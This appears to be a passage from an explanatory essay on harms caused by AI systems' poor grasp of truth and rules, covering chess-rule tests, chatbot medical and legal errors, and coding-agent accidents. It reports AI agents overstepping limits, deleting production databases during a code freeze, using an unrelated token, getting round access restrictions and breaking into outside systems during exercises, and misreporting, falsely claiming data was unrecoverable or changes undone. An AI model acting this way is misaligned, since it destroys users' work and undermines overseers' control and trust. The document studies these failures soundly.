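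GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that doesn't reason before it moves, kept to the rules better than Claude Fable 5.2. Its close relative GPT-3.5 Turbo managed only 47.8%. The likely reason is that the Instruct version simply continues a text, which it can do well when a chess game is written out as a list of moves. How developers trained a model, and the form in which it receives the game, can affect the legality of its moves more than its general ability does.

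Small failure rates also add up over a game. If 98.2% of a model's moves are legal and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal attempt is 0.982⁴⁰, or about 48%. If 99.5% are legal, the chance is about 82%. An illegal attempt hardly matters on a chess server, because the server rejects it and the model can try again.

### From the rules of chess to instructions

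It is uncertain whether these results predict how an agent will treat an operating rule, because a chess test can't show what a model does when breaking a rule would help it. But some of the chess experiments also include operating rules, in their instructions about how to answer, so it is possible to compare these with the rules of chess within a single prompt.

Pleiss and colleagues required every answer to be a single object in JSON, a standard data format, with a justification of at most three sentences. They told the model twice to return only JSON and warned that any deviation would count as a failure. GPT-3.5 almost always used the required notation for moves, and software failed to parse only 0.2% of them, but 74.7% of its moves were illegal. Claude Opus 4.6 knew the rules of chess far better, with 30% of its moves illegal overall, but software couldn't parse 14.4% of its answers.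 GPT-3.5 therefore did worse on the constitutive rules and better on the operating rules, so in this comparison failures on one did not predict failures on the other.

Within Claude's own results, on the other hand, the two went together. Claude ran into the length limit in 201 of its 1,500 answers, and every one of those began with a passage of free reasoning, which the instructions forbade. Two hundred of them concerned unfamiliar positions and none a familiar one. (These answers raise Claude's share of illegal moves on unfamiliar boards. Without them it would be 54.3% instead of 72.0%.)

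Claude's separate reasoning mode was off, so it could work through a hard position only in its reply, which broke the instruction to answer at once. It did this in 40% of the unfamiliar positions. It seems to have known the rule but broken it to do the task, though Pleiss and colleagues did not test this explanation. Operating rules are vulnerable to this kind of failure in a way that the rules of chess are not. For example, an agent with a bug to fix during a code freeze can finish the job only by making a forbidden change.

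The answers on impossible positions suggest a different cause. Hu and colleagues told the models to return no score for an illegal position. A model could break this rule by missing the illegality, or by noticing it and giving a score anyway. DeepSeek Chat, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke it 571 times in total. Among all six models, only one answer, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, named a violation and still gave a score. A model may notice more than it writes down, but judging by the answers, the models broke the rule almost entirely because they missed the illegality.

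Another comparison would be to give the model a list of legal moves, so that it only has to follow an instruction to choose from the list and doesn't need to know the rules of chess. *ChessBench* (2026), a text written by Claude about a public set of chess results, reports that such a list raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. These numbers deserve little weight, because the 8% is hard to reconcile with the Lichess-scale table, where at least 85% of the moves made by every version of Claude Opus were legal. If the 73% is roughly right, the model still gave a move that wasn't on the list more than a quarter of the time.

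In tests outside chess, written instructions also influenced models without fully controlling them. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties in their prompts, leading models became more cautious, but not cautious enough. Nguyen and Salim's instruction not to fact-check a user's beliefs prevented many but not all wrong answers. Someone who writes an instruction therefore can't assume that a model will follow it every time.

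A model's chess record is a poor guide to whether it will respect a code freeze. Both kinds of failure can result from missing or misreading a fact about the current situation, and better tracking of the situation should help in those cases. It won't help when the agent knows the rule and the relevant facts but gives more weight to completing the task. Marcus's remedy of explicit world models would therefore address only part of the problem, because an agent with a perfect record of which files are frozen could still change them.

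Another approach is to enforce the rule with ordinary code. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a neural network to evaluate positions, but ordinary code determines which moves are legal, and the network can't add to them. A company can enforce a code freeze in the same way by withdrawing the agent's permission to change files. Any change the agent attempts then fails, whether or not it has understood the freeze. This works only for rules that someone can express as permissions. It wouldn't work for "Delete only what the customer no longer needs", because ordinary code can't determine what the customer needs.

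## Harm from false statements in medicine, law and public information

The third premise of the accident argument is that the models' failings cause harm. Showing that a false statement harmed someone requires a record of what the model wrote, evidence that a person acted on it, and evidence that this person suffered a loss they would otherwise have avoided. Court cases often provide all three, but medical cases almost never do, so most of the medical evidence comes from experiments in which nobody was ill.

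### A substitute for table salt

After consulting ChatGPT, a 60-year-old man replaced his table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide from the internet for three months. He had read about the harms of table salt and wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. He then went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, but within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, so doctors kept him in hospital against his will and gave him an antipsychotic drug. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, over 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week stay and explained what he had been eating.

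The man certainly had bromide poisoning and said he had consulted ChatGPT, but nobody knows what it wrote. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), who reported the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had no access to his chat record and infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0. He had read that bromide can replace chloride, though they think this was probably about other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and mentioned that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Later accounts claim more than this evidence supports. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, for example, states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap.

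ChatGPT's answer may have been true if it was about cleaning, but the model lacked the information that the man meant to eat the bromide. This is the same sort of gap as when an agent lacks information about which database it is connected to. A doctor would presumably have asked. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition and tell users not to rely on the output as a sole source. Those terms leave users to check the answers themselves, and this man went ahead even though he had studied nutrition at college.

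### People with chatbots and people without

A single poisoning cannot show how often chatbots mislead people. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Then 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, chose a step on the scale and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers assigned each person at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used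 a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right step less than 44.2% of the time.

Part of the loss occurred apparently because people gave the models too little information. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out something the model needed, and in seven of those the person supplied more later. The rest of the loss occurred because people often saw the right condition in the conversation and then left it out of their answer.

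The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

People in the control group, who had no chatbot, chose the right step about as often as people with one, so the experiment doesn't show that the chatbots led anyone to a worse decision about whether to see a doctor. But the chatbots did make people worse at identifying what might be wrong. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Bad advice from a chatbot is dangerous, but it adds to overall harm only if the person would have done better with a search engine or a phone call.

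The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Their users may not do better, however, because the models' medical knowledge was not what limited users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on examination questions about a topic while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, so a developer who tests only on simulated patients will overestimate how well real users do.

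### Missed emergencies

Tests from 2026 cover newer systems, but most use a prepared message in place of a patient. The test that drew the most attention examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 partly to advise people on how soon to see a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were.

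That figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. The service missed nothing in 128 further answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. Its explanations in the asthma case are more worrying. It correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then argued that he could wait a day or two because he was "still speaking in full sentences".

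Adding an irrelevant fact could also switch off a safeguard. One message came from a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering a crisis line appeared all 16 times when the message described only his symptoms, but never when it also included normal blood results.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected that nobody consults a chatbot with a prompt like the test's, which demanded a single letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave the basic versions of the 60 cases to six other leading models. On the cases behind the 52% figure, these models rated the emergency too low in 17% of answers with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the cases read like a patient's own message and the models answered freely, and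 21% when the models answered the same messages with a letter.

Free answers look worst here largely because of the scoring. All the answers scored as misses recommended same-day care, which the scale counts as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. Also, 60% of the free answers made the advice to escalate depend on something the patient had to check or report. A reader who follows such advice properly may be safe, but the transcripts from the Bean experiment give reason to doubt that most readers would do so.

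Wider tests give lower rates for the leading systems. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that 15 chatbots rated psychiatric emergencies too low in 23 of 415 trials, or 5.5%. All 23 answers still recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, often because the patient lacked active suicidal intent or another textbook sign. Across all levels of urgency, 97% of errors were too cautious. Too much caution crowds emergency departments, but it rarely kills the person asking. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk cases involving breathing problems too low, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

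Those psychiatric messages contained every fact the chatbot needed, unlike messages from real patients. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) came closer to real use by revealing each case in stages, and at some stages the only correct response was to ask for more information. Eleven models did so 19.0% of the time when given only the patient's words, and 33.5% of the time when also instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Their most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment straight away. When a case required urgent care, GPT-5.5 without the added instruction failed to recommend it 15.7% of the time, and HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, 86.3% of the time under the same condition.

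Some of these failures may be artefacts, because Hua and colleagues capped answers at 300 tokens, which may have cut off questions in longer answers. By their screening, though, the cap could have affected only about 14% of the answers given without the instruction. The low rate of asking also fits the bromide case, where one question about the substitute's purpose would probably have been enough. The models in these tests mostly have the relevant medical knowledge. Their errors more often come from answering without enough information about the patient, or from giving too little weight to a sign they were given.

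### Invented cases in court

Law has much better records of such cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and got the reply that it was. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and Schwartz eventually gave the court his exchanges with ChatGPT, so the record covers every step from the program's output to his reliance on it.

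On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that Mata's two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. Mata's claim failed because he had sued too late, so the invented cases did him little further harm. The case made the problem famous, although eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) refers to a list that includes a ruling from eight days earlier.

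Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains that list, a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. At the end of 2025 it held about 712 decisions, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database two days later and broke down the American entries:

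| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, 2023 | 4 |
| Lawyers, 2024 | 14 |
| Lawyers, 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyers, 2026 to 12 October | 361 |

(About 20 entries concern others, such as expert witnesses, and one of the lawyers' entries has no date.)

An entry means that a court discussed the use of AI and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though a few entries rest on unconfirmed allegations. The total is therefore not a count of sanctions, although people often quote it as one. Of the 587 entries for lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The largest sum, $110,204.38, came from an Oregon case in which the judge found a cover-up because the fake citations had been deleted but the legal claims they supported had been left in place.

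The rise in court filings found to contain AI errors does not show that models have become less accurate, because more people now use them for legal work and judges know what to look for. No one has counted the filings in which AI made no mistake, or those in which nobody noticed one.

Tools made for lawyers haven't solved the problem. Vaquill counted 117 entries for American lawyers that name a tool. About 57 of these name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to the legal profession. Many such products retrieve real documents before they answer, the kind of epistemic grounding that should help most with citations. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems of this type. The article also reports that invented citations have ended up in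 legal databases because courts name the invented cases in their opinions, and the databases' publishers have had to decide how to display them.

Language models can invent witness testimony as well as legal precedents, as a sanction from September 2026 shows. Stephen Aarons was appealing the murder conviction of a client sentenced to life in prison. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials, and told the judges he had expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, apparently including statements about what the gunman was wearing. Aarons called it an honest mistake. *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board.

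The incentive to guess explains an invented precedent fairly well, since a model that has no suitable case to cite may produce a plausible one. It explains Aarons's witnesses less well, because the real testimony was presumably in the material he supplied. That depends on how good the automatic transcript was and how much of it the program processed, and neither is on record. The client has a new lawyer, and his appeal was still pending in September. His case has at least been delayed, but nobody can yet say whether the false brief damaged his chances.

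Law probably has so many documented cases because its errors are easy to catch. The opposing side can search a database to see whether a cited decision exists, and has a reason to do so. The penalties also fall mostly on the person who should have checked. Opponents and judges lose time, which is a real harm, but few of these cases involve a loss that a court couldn't correct.

### Voting rules and a government report

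Harm from false public information is harder to trace. Voting deadlines and polling places, for example, change between elections, so a chatbot's answer may be wrong even though it was right when the model was trained. A voter who trusts it may go to the wrong place or arrive a day late, and lose the chance to vote in that election. Counting the votes lost this way would require knowing how many people asked, how many believed a wrong answer, and how many of those also saw an official notice.

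Invented references have reached governments too. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the consulting firm Deloitte would repay part of its A$440,000 fee for a review of Australia's welfare compliance system. The published report cited academic works that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model from OpenAI, though Deloitte didn't say whether the model had caused the errors. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors because the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book well outside her field. The government department said that the recommendations stood. The documented harm is some wasted money and lost trust, and there is no sign that anyone lost a welfare payment because of the errors.

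### Lawsuits over deaths

The most serious allegations are in lawsuits by bereaved families, mostly over suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. The companies agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused those deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI responded in November that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It argued that he had been at risk for years, that he had got round its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raine family has the chat logs, unlike the doctors in the bromide case, but a suicide usually has several causes, and no one can tell from a log what would have happened without the chatbot. The kind of failure is also in dispute. The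 complaints mainly describe chatbots that agreed with a distressed person, deepened his dependence on them and failed to intervene, which resembles sycophancy or poor product design more than factual error. A suit from December 2025 is closer to a case of false statements, because it alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusions about his mother before he killed her and himself. These deaths may be the worst harm that chatbots have done, but so far there is only weak evidence that a poor grasp of truth caused them.

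### Readers who can't or don't check

In the documented cases, somebody accepted a statement without checking it against anything outside the model. Schwartz tried to check, but he did so by asking ChatGPT. Aarons could have searched his own transcript for the witnesses' names. Both were professionals with the means to find the error, and avoiding the harm would have taken no special skill.

Bean and colleagues measured how well patients can filter what chatbots tell them. Of the conditions the models suggested in conversation, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those people listed afterwards, so choosing among the suggestions barely improved accuracy. The models' apparent confidence does not help people spot errors either. One participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but the chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested reported high confidence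 in 95.6% of their ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies they missed.

Documented harms are also the ones that somebody eventually checked. A database like Charlotin's would not include the small errors that worry Wachter and colleagues most, which experts also miss. If a man with worsening asthma followed a chatbot's advice to wait until tomorrow and died overnight, his death would probably be attributed to asthma, and nobody would have a reason to read the conversation.

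## Harm from wrong actions by software agents

Accidents caused by software agents usually leave better evidence than harm from a chatbot's bad advice. A log often records the damaging command, the time, and the account that issued it, so investigators don't have to establish whether a person acted on what the model wrote. But the log may not show why the agent issued the command, and most people who describe these accidents may be biased because they are defending a product or accounting for a loss.

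### A deletion during a code freeze

Replit is a platform where people describe an app in ordinary language and an agent builds it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using it to build an app for its members. According to SaaStr, after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

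Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. Fortune (2025) describes a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters. Just before the deletion, database queries had returned no results. This can mean that the data is missing or that the query is wrong, and the agent ran destructive commands apparently without checking which was true.

Those commands reached live data because the app had only one database, used for both development and live operation. Developers routinely wipe development databases, sometimes several times a day. Nobody at SaaStr had realised that the development database also held the live data, and the agent may have made the same mistake. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce one.

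The agent then falsely claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack quotes, describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it should have abstained. Lemkin tried to restore the data anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, a reversible loss would have become permanent, so the false statement was at least as dangerous as the deletion.

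Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. According to Tom's Hardware, the company began to give each app separate databases for development and live use. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's records even if the agent had made the same mistakes and broken the freeze. The shared database was therefore a cause of the harm, along with the agent's failure to keep to the freeze.

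### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed an AI agent for the loss of his customers' data. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database.

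Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, to carry out the deletion, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave full control over the company's account at Railway, the firm that hosted the database. The agent deleted the volume with one command. The volume turned out to hold the live data, and Railway's backups of that volume also disappeared from view.

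The agent did not check which environments used the volume. In an explanation it wrote afterwards, it said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is close to the imagined engineer's agent that deletes rows from the wrong database. Better knowledge of what "production" means would not have helped, because the assumption it described already treats staging as separate from other environments. The agent instead lacked a fact about one volume, which it could have looked up. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disagrees, writing in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a human knows staging and production are different, whereas an agent often doesn't.

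Crane also writes that the agent admitted to violating every safety rule it had. The one rule about destructive actions that the agent's explanation quotes covers "git commands", which manage versions of program code, and deleting a storage volume isn't one of those. A sensible colleague would see that the rule's purpose extends to databases, and so does the agent's explanation, but only after the event. The case is therefore a weaker example of a broken rule than Replit's, where the instruction plainly covered what the agent did. (The explanation also quotes a rule never to guess, and the agent does seem to have broken that one.)

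Crane complains that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful and that he had no warning of this. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway made it easy to create one with more access than needed. He also concedes that a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect at once, while the same deletion on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway had reason to know this was dangerous. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, another customer asks Railway to restore a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. An employee answers that this kind of deletion is immediate and permanent, as Railway warns in its documentation.

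When Crane published his account, the newest backup he could use was three months old. People were arriving on a Saturday morning to collect cars from his customers, and the customers had no record of who these people were. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The three months of data were missing for more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the whole database, as both Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware report, and it now delays all such deletions by 48 hours.

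### A bill after six months

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a complaint on GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults, about a case in which nothing broke. A developer had asked Claude Code to set up a database and related services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, for a development dataset of 35 megabytes, about as much data as a few dozen photographs.

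The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and created duplicates of services that the developer already had. It had not checked the size of the data, the price list or what was already running. It gave no warning about cost, and the database worked, so the developer had no reason to investigate. Six months later, a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost roughly $30.

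The developer had given the agent permission to create cloud services, which also allowed it to spend money. The agent broke no rule, because none forbade an expensive choice. A person setting up a test database would usually assume it should be cheap and not think to say so. Al Hasan and Biswas treat the money as lost. Requiring confirmation before a purchase, or setting a spending limit on the account, would probably have prevented most of the loss.

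### A wrong file, a lost instruction and a missing syllabus

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, watched his accident happen. He wanted to put a new website on the same cloud infrastructure as his courses. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against sharing it, but Grigorev thought two separate setups weren't worth the trouble. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases and lists them in a "state file". According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and he and Claude began removing what they took to be duplicates.

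In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev explains that Claude had meanwhile unpacked an archive and replaced the current Terraform state file with an older one, which he didn't notice. When Claude proposed running Terraform's command to destroy everything listed in the state file, the step seemed logical to him, so he allowed it. The file now listed the live course platform, and the command removed its database, network and servers. It also deleted two and a half years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data about a day later. Claude's general advice to keep the projects separate had been good, but Claude was wrong about what the state file contained, and so was Grigorev, who was supervising it.

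An agent can also lose an instruction when a session grows too long. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software around it replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how this affected an assistant that was sorting her email. She had told it to suggest messages for deletion and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the software summarized the session and left out her instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. However well a model understands rules, it can't follow one that is no longer in its input. The remedy is to store such an instruction where it won't be summarized or, better, not to give the assistant the ability to delete.

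In the autumn of 2026, Claude deleted William Baude's syllabus while renumbering pages. As in the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS accidents, the agent had far more access than its task required, and a copy elsewhere saved most or all of the data. Agents had become far more capable between Replit's accident and Baude's, but the permissions that made the harm possible had not changed much.

### 547 confirmed failures

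Cases like these got attention because they were dramatic or because their victims wrote well. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to find out what else goes wrong, by collecting 16,586 reports that users had filed on GitHub about 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these down to 789 candidates. People then read the candidates and discarded feature requests, users' own setup errors and ordinary bugs, which left 547 failures that had done or threatened real damage during normal use. The commonest kinds were these:

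| What the agent did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Destroyed data, code or files without permission | 134 |
| Got round an access restriction | 100 |
| Lost track of earlier instructions or of the project's state | 89 |
| Claimed, without evidence, to have done something | 86 |

(One report can count towards several rows.)

These categories overlap in practice. One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had undone the change. Separately, it added a software library without checking that the library would run on the developer's live servers, and the service crashed. The developer's report describes a broken rule, a false statement and an unchecked fact, so assigning it to a single category would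 be artificial.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 176 of the 547 failures as high severity and 150 as critical. These labels sound worse than the harm they describe. "High" means severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work. "Critical" means immediate and irreversible, and the examples are a $2,400 Azure bill, though that harm was not immediate, and a session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. The scale measures damage to a software project, so "critical" would cover both a serious setback for one developer and the collapse of a bank's payment system. At least one of the 547 failures was a near miss, in which an agent relied on a project note that was eight days out of date, concluded that the login system was broken and proposed to replace working code.

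The researchers also looked for causes, and concluded that in 244 cases the agent had put the task ahead of an instruction. They attributed 136 cases to a false picture of the system and 105 to a failure to retrieve its current state. Again, a case can have several causes. These results support the accident argument's claim about rules somewhat more than its claim about truth. But GitHub reports rarely include a full record of what happened inside a session. When Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 reports more closely, they traced nine failures to the model and six to the software around it. Fifteen reports are far too few to generalise from, but they show that the model is not always the cause.

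Over 65% of the failures arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up systems. These tasks aren't necessarily the riskiest, because they may also be the most common. The 3.3% figure (547 out of 16,586) is a share of complaints. It doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people seldom file complaints about sessions that went well.

### 20,574 ordinary sessions

Measuring how often something goes wrong requires examining sessions that nobody complained about. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public. A language model searched them for episodes in which the developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done, and further checks left 16,118 episodes. The researchers call these episodes "misalignment", a term they use for any visible breakdown between a developer and an agent,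 including a simple misunderstanding.

In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% did damage to the system that was easy to reverse, such as a program that no longer ran. Only 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. In another, an agent published a release without confirmation.

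The typical failure is therefore an annoyance. In both studies, the most common failure was breaking developers' explicit instructions, which happened in 38.33% of the episodes and 40.4% of the GitHub reports. The definitions differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that an agent that deletes a database during a freeze has something in common with one that keeps asking for confirmation after its user has told it not to. The difference in harm would then depend largely on what the agent could reach. Tang and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Among the episodes that damaged a system, 7.82% of those with command-line agents affected something outside the project, such as a live service, compared with 1.60% of those with agents inside a code editor, where people tend to watch more closely.

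The figure of 11 may be too low. The method detects only what a developer objected to within the session, so it would have missed the Azure database, whose owner was satisfied for six months. The developers had also chosen to publish their sessions, which a company with a valuable live database is less likely to do. Severity was also the hardest thing to judge. On a sample of 100 episodes, the language model that assigned the severity labels matched human experts only 64% of the time, and a handful of wrong labels could change a count of 11 considerably. But even if the true number were ten times higher, fewer than 1% of the episodes would have done lasting damage.

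The low figure is also partly due to developers catching agents' mistakes. In 91.49% of the episodes with a recorded outcome, the agent corrected its work only after the developer pushed back. It corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers will keep catching mistakes this way as people leave agents to work alone for longer, and Grigorev's accident shows that an agent can do harm even when someone is watching.

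### What incident registers can and cannot show

Several groups keep registers of AI accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes one made specifically for agents. The register holds 487 records from 2022 to September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation, and it merges different reports of the same event. Of the 487, 92 were failures that no attacker had triggered, and 87 of those harmed someone. Agents can therefore do damage without being attacked, but all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known safety test for agents, involve an attacker.

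The registry also covers machines such as self-driving vehicles, so not all of the 92 failures are relevant to language models. Based on a breakdown by Kumar and colleagues, only 38 of them involved a generative AI system that itself took the action, and 34 of those 38 did real harm.

A register can show that a kind of accident happens and how it came about, but not how likely it is, because no register records how many times people used an agent. Without that number, a falling accident rate can look like a rising one. Al Hasan and Biswas counted twice as many problems in July 2025 as in June, and the monthly count stayed high for the rest of the year. Tang and colleagues measured breakdowns per message that users sent, and found that this rate fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Both findings can be true if many more people started to use agents.

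Selection also distorts comparisons within a register. In Kumar and colleagues' data, 8% of the records about simple assistants involve actual harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Nearly all the records about assistants come from security researchers who demonstrated a weakness without hurting anyone, so the difference doesn't show that autonomy makes agents about seven times as dangerous. Among failures with no attacker, all four involving assistants did harm, as did 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous agents, so the gap disappears. But failures that hurt nobody seldom reach a register, so this doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. Kumar and colleagues warn against such readings, and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

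A quoted claim may be wrong or out of date. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page still lists the Replit accident as "Leading to Loss of Production Data", although Lemkin recovered the data. A news report on PocketOS in the same database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives the date as "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. Neither error matters much by itself, but first reports of an accident tend to come out while the damage looks worst, and good news a few days later gets less attention.

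### Agents as witnesses

Many accounts of these accidents rely on the agent's own explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when asked. Crane calls the PocketOS agent's explanation a confession and presents it as proof of which rules the agent ignored.

An agent's explanation of its own error is weak evidence of the cause, as Claude's apology to Baude was, because a list of faults is a likely reply to an angry user whatever the cause. Investigators can check parts of the explanation against the log. If the PocketOS agent wrote that it had not checked the volume, and the log contains no such check, the statement is true. But no log can confirm that the agent "guessed", let alone that Replit's agent panicked.

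The problem also affects research. Al Hasan and Biswas illustrate some of the causes they identify with agents' admissions, including "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." They note that words like "deception" describe a pattern in the output, not an intention, and the same caution should apply to an agent's stated motives. Replaying an accident many times and changing one condition at a time would give better evidence of its causes.

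Human witnesses have their own reasons to blame or excuse the machine. Headlines blamed an AI agent for the loss of a season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed it to human error. A count of agent accidents based on headlines would have wrongly included this one. Grigorev's case could mislead in the opposite direction. Claude swapped the state file and ran the command, but Grigorev takes responsibility in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and the title of his own account says that he dropped the database.

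## Telling an accident from a wrong aim

In July 2026 Anthropic relied too heavily on its models' own explanations when it assessed why several Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the real internet. They often wrote that their targets were part of a simulation, so Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that description on 9 September. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about harm while trying to finish the task.

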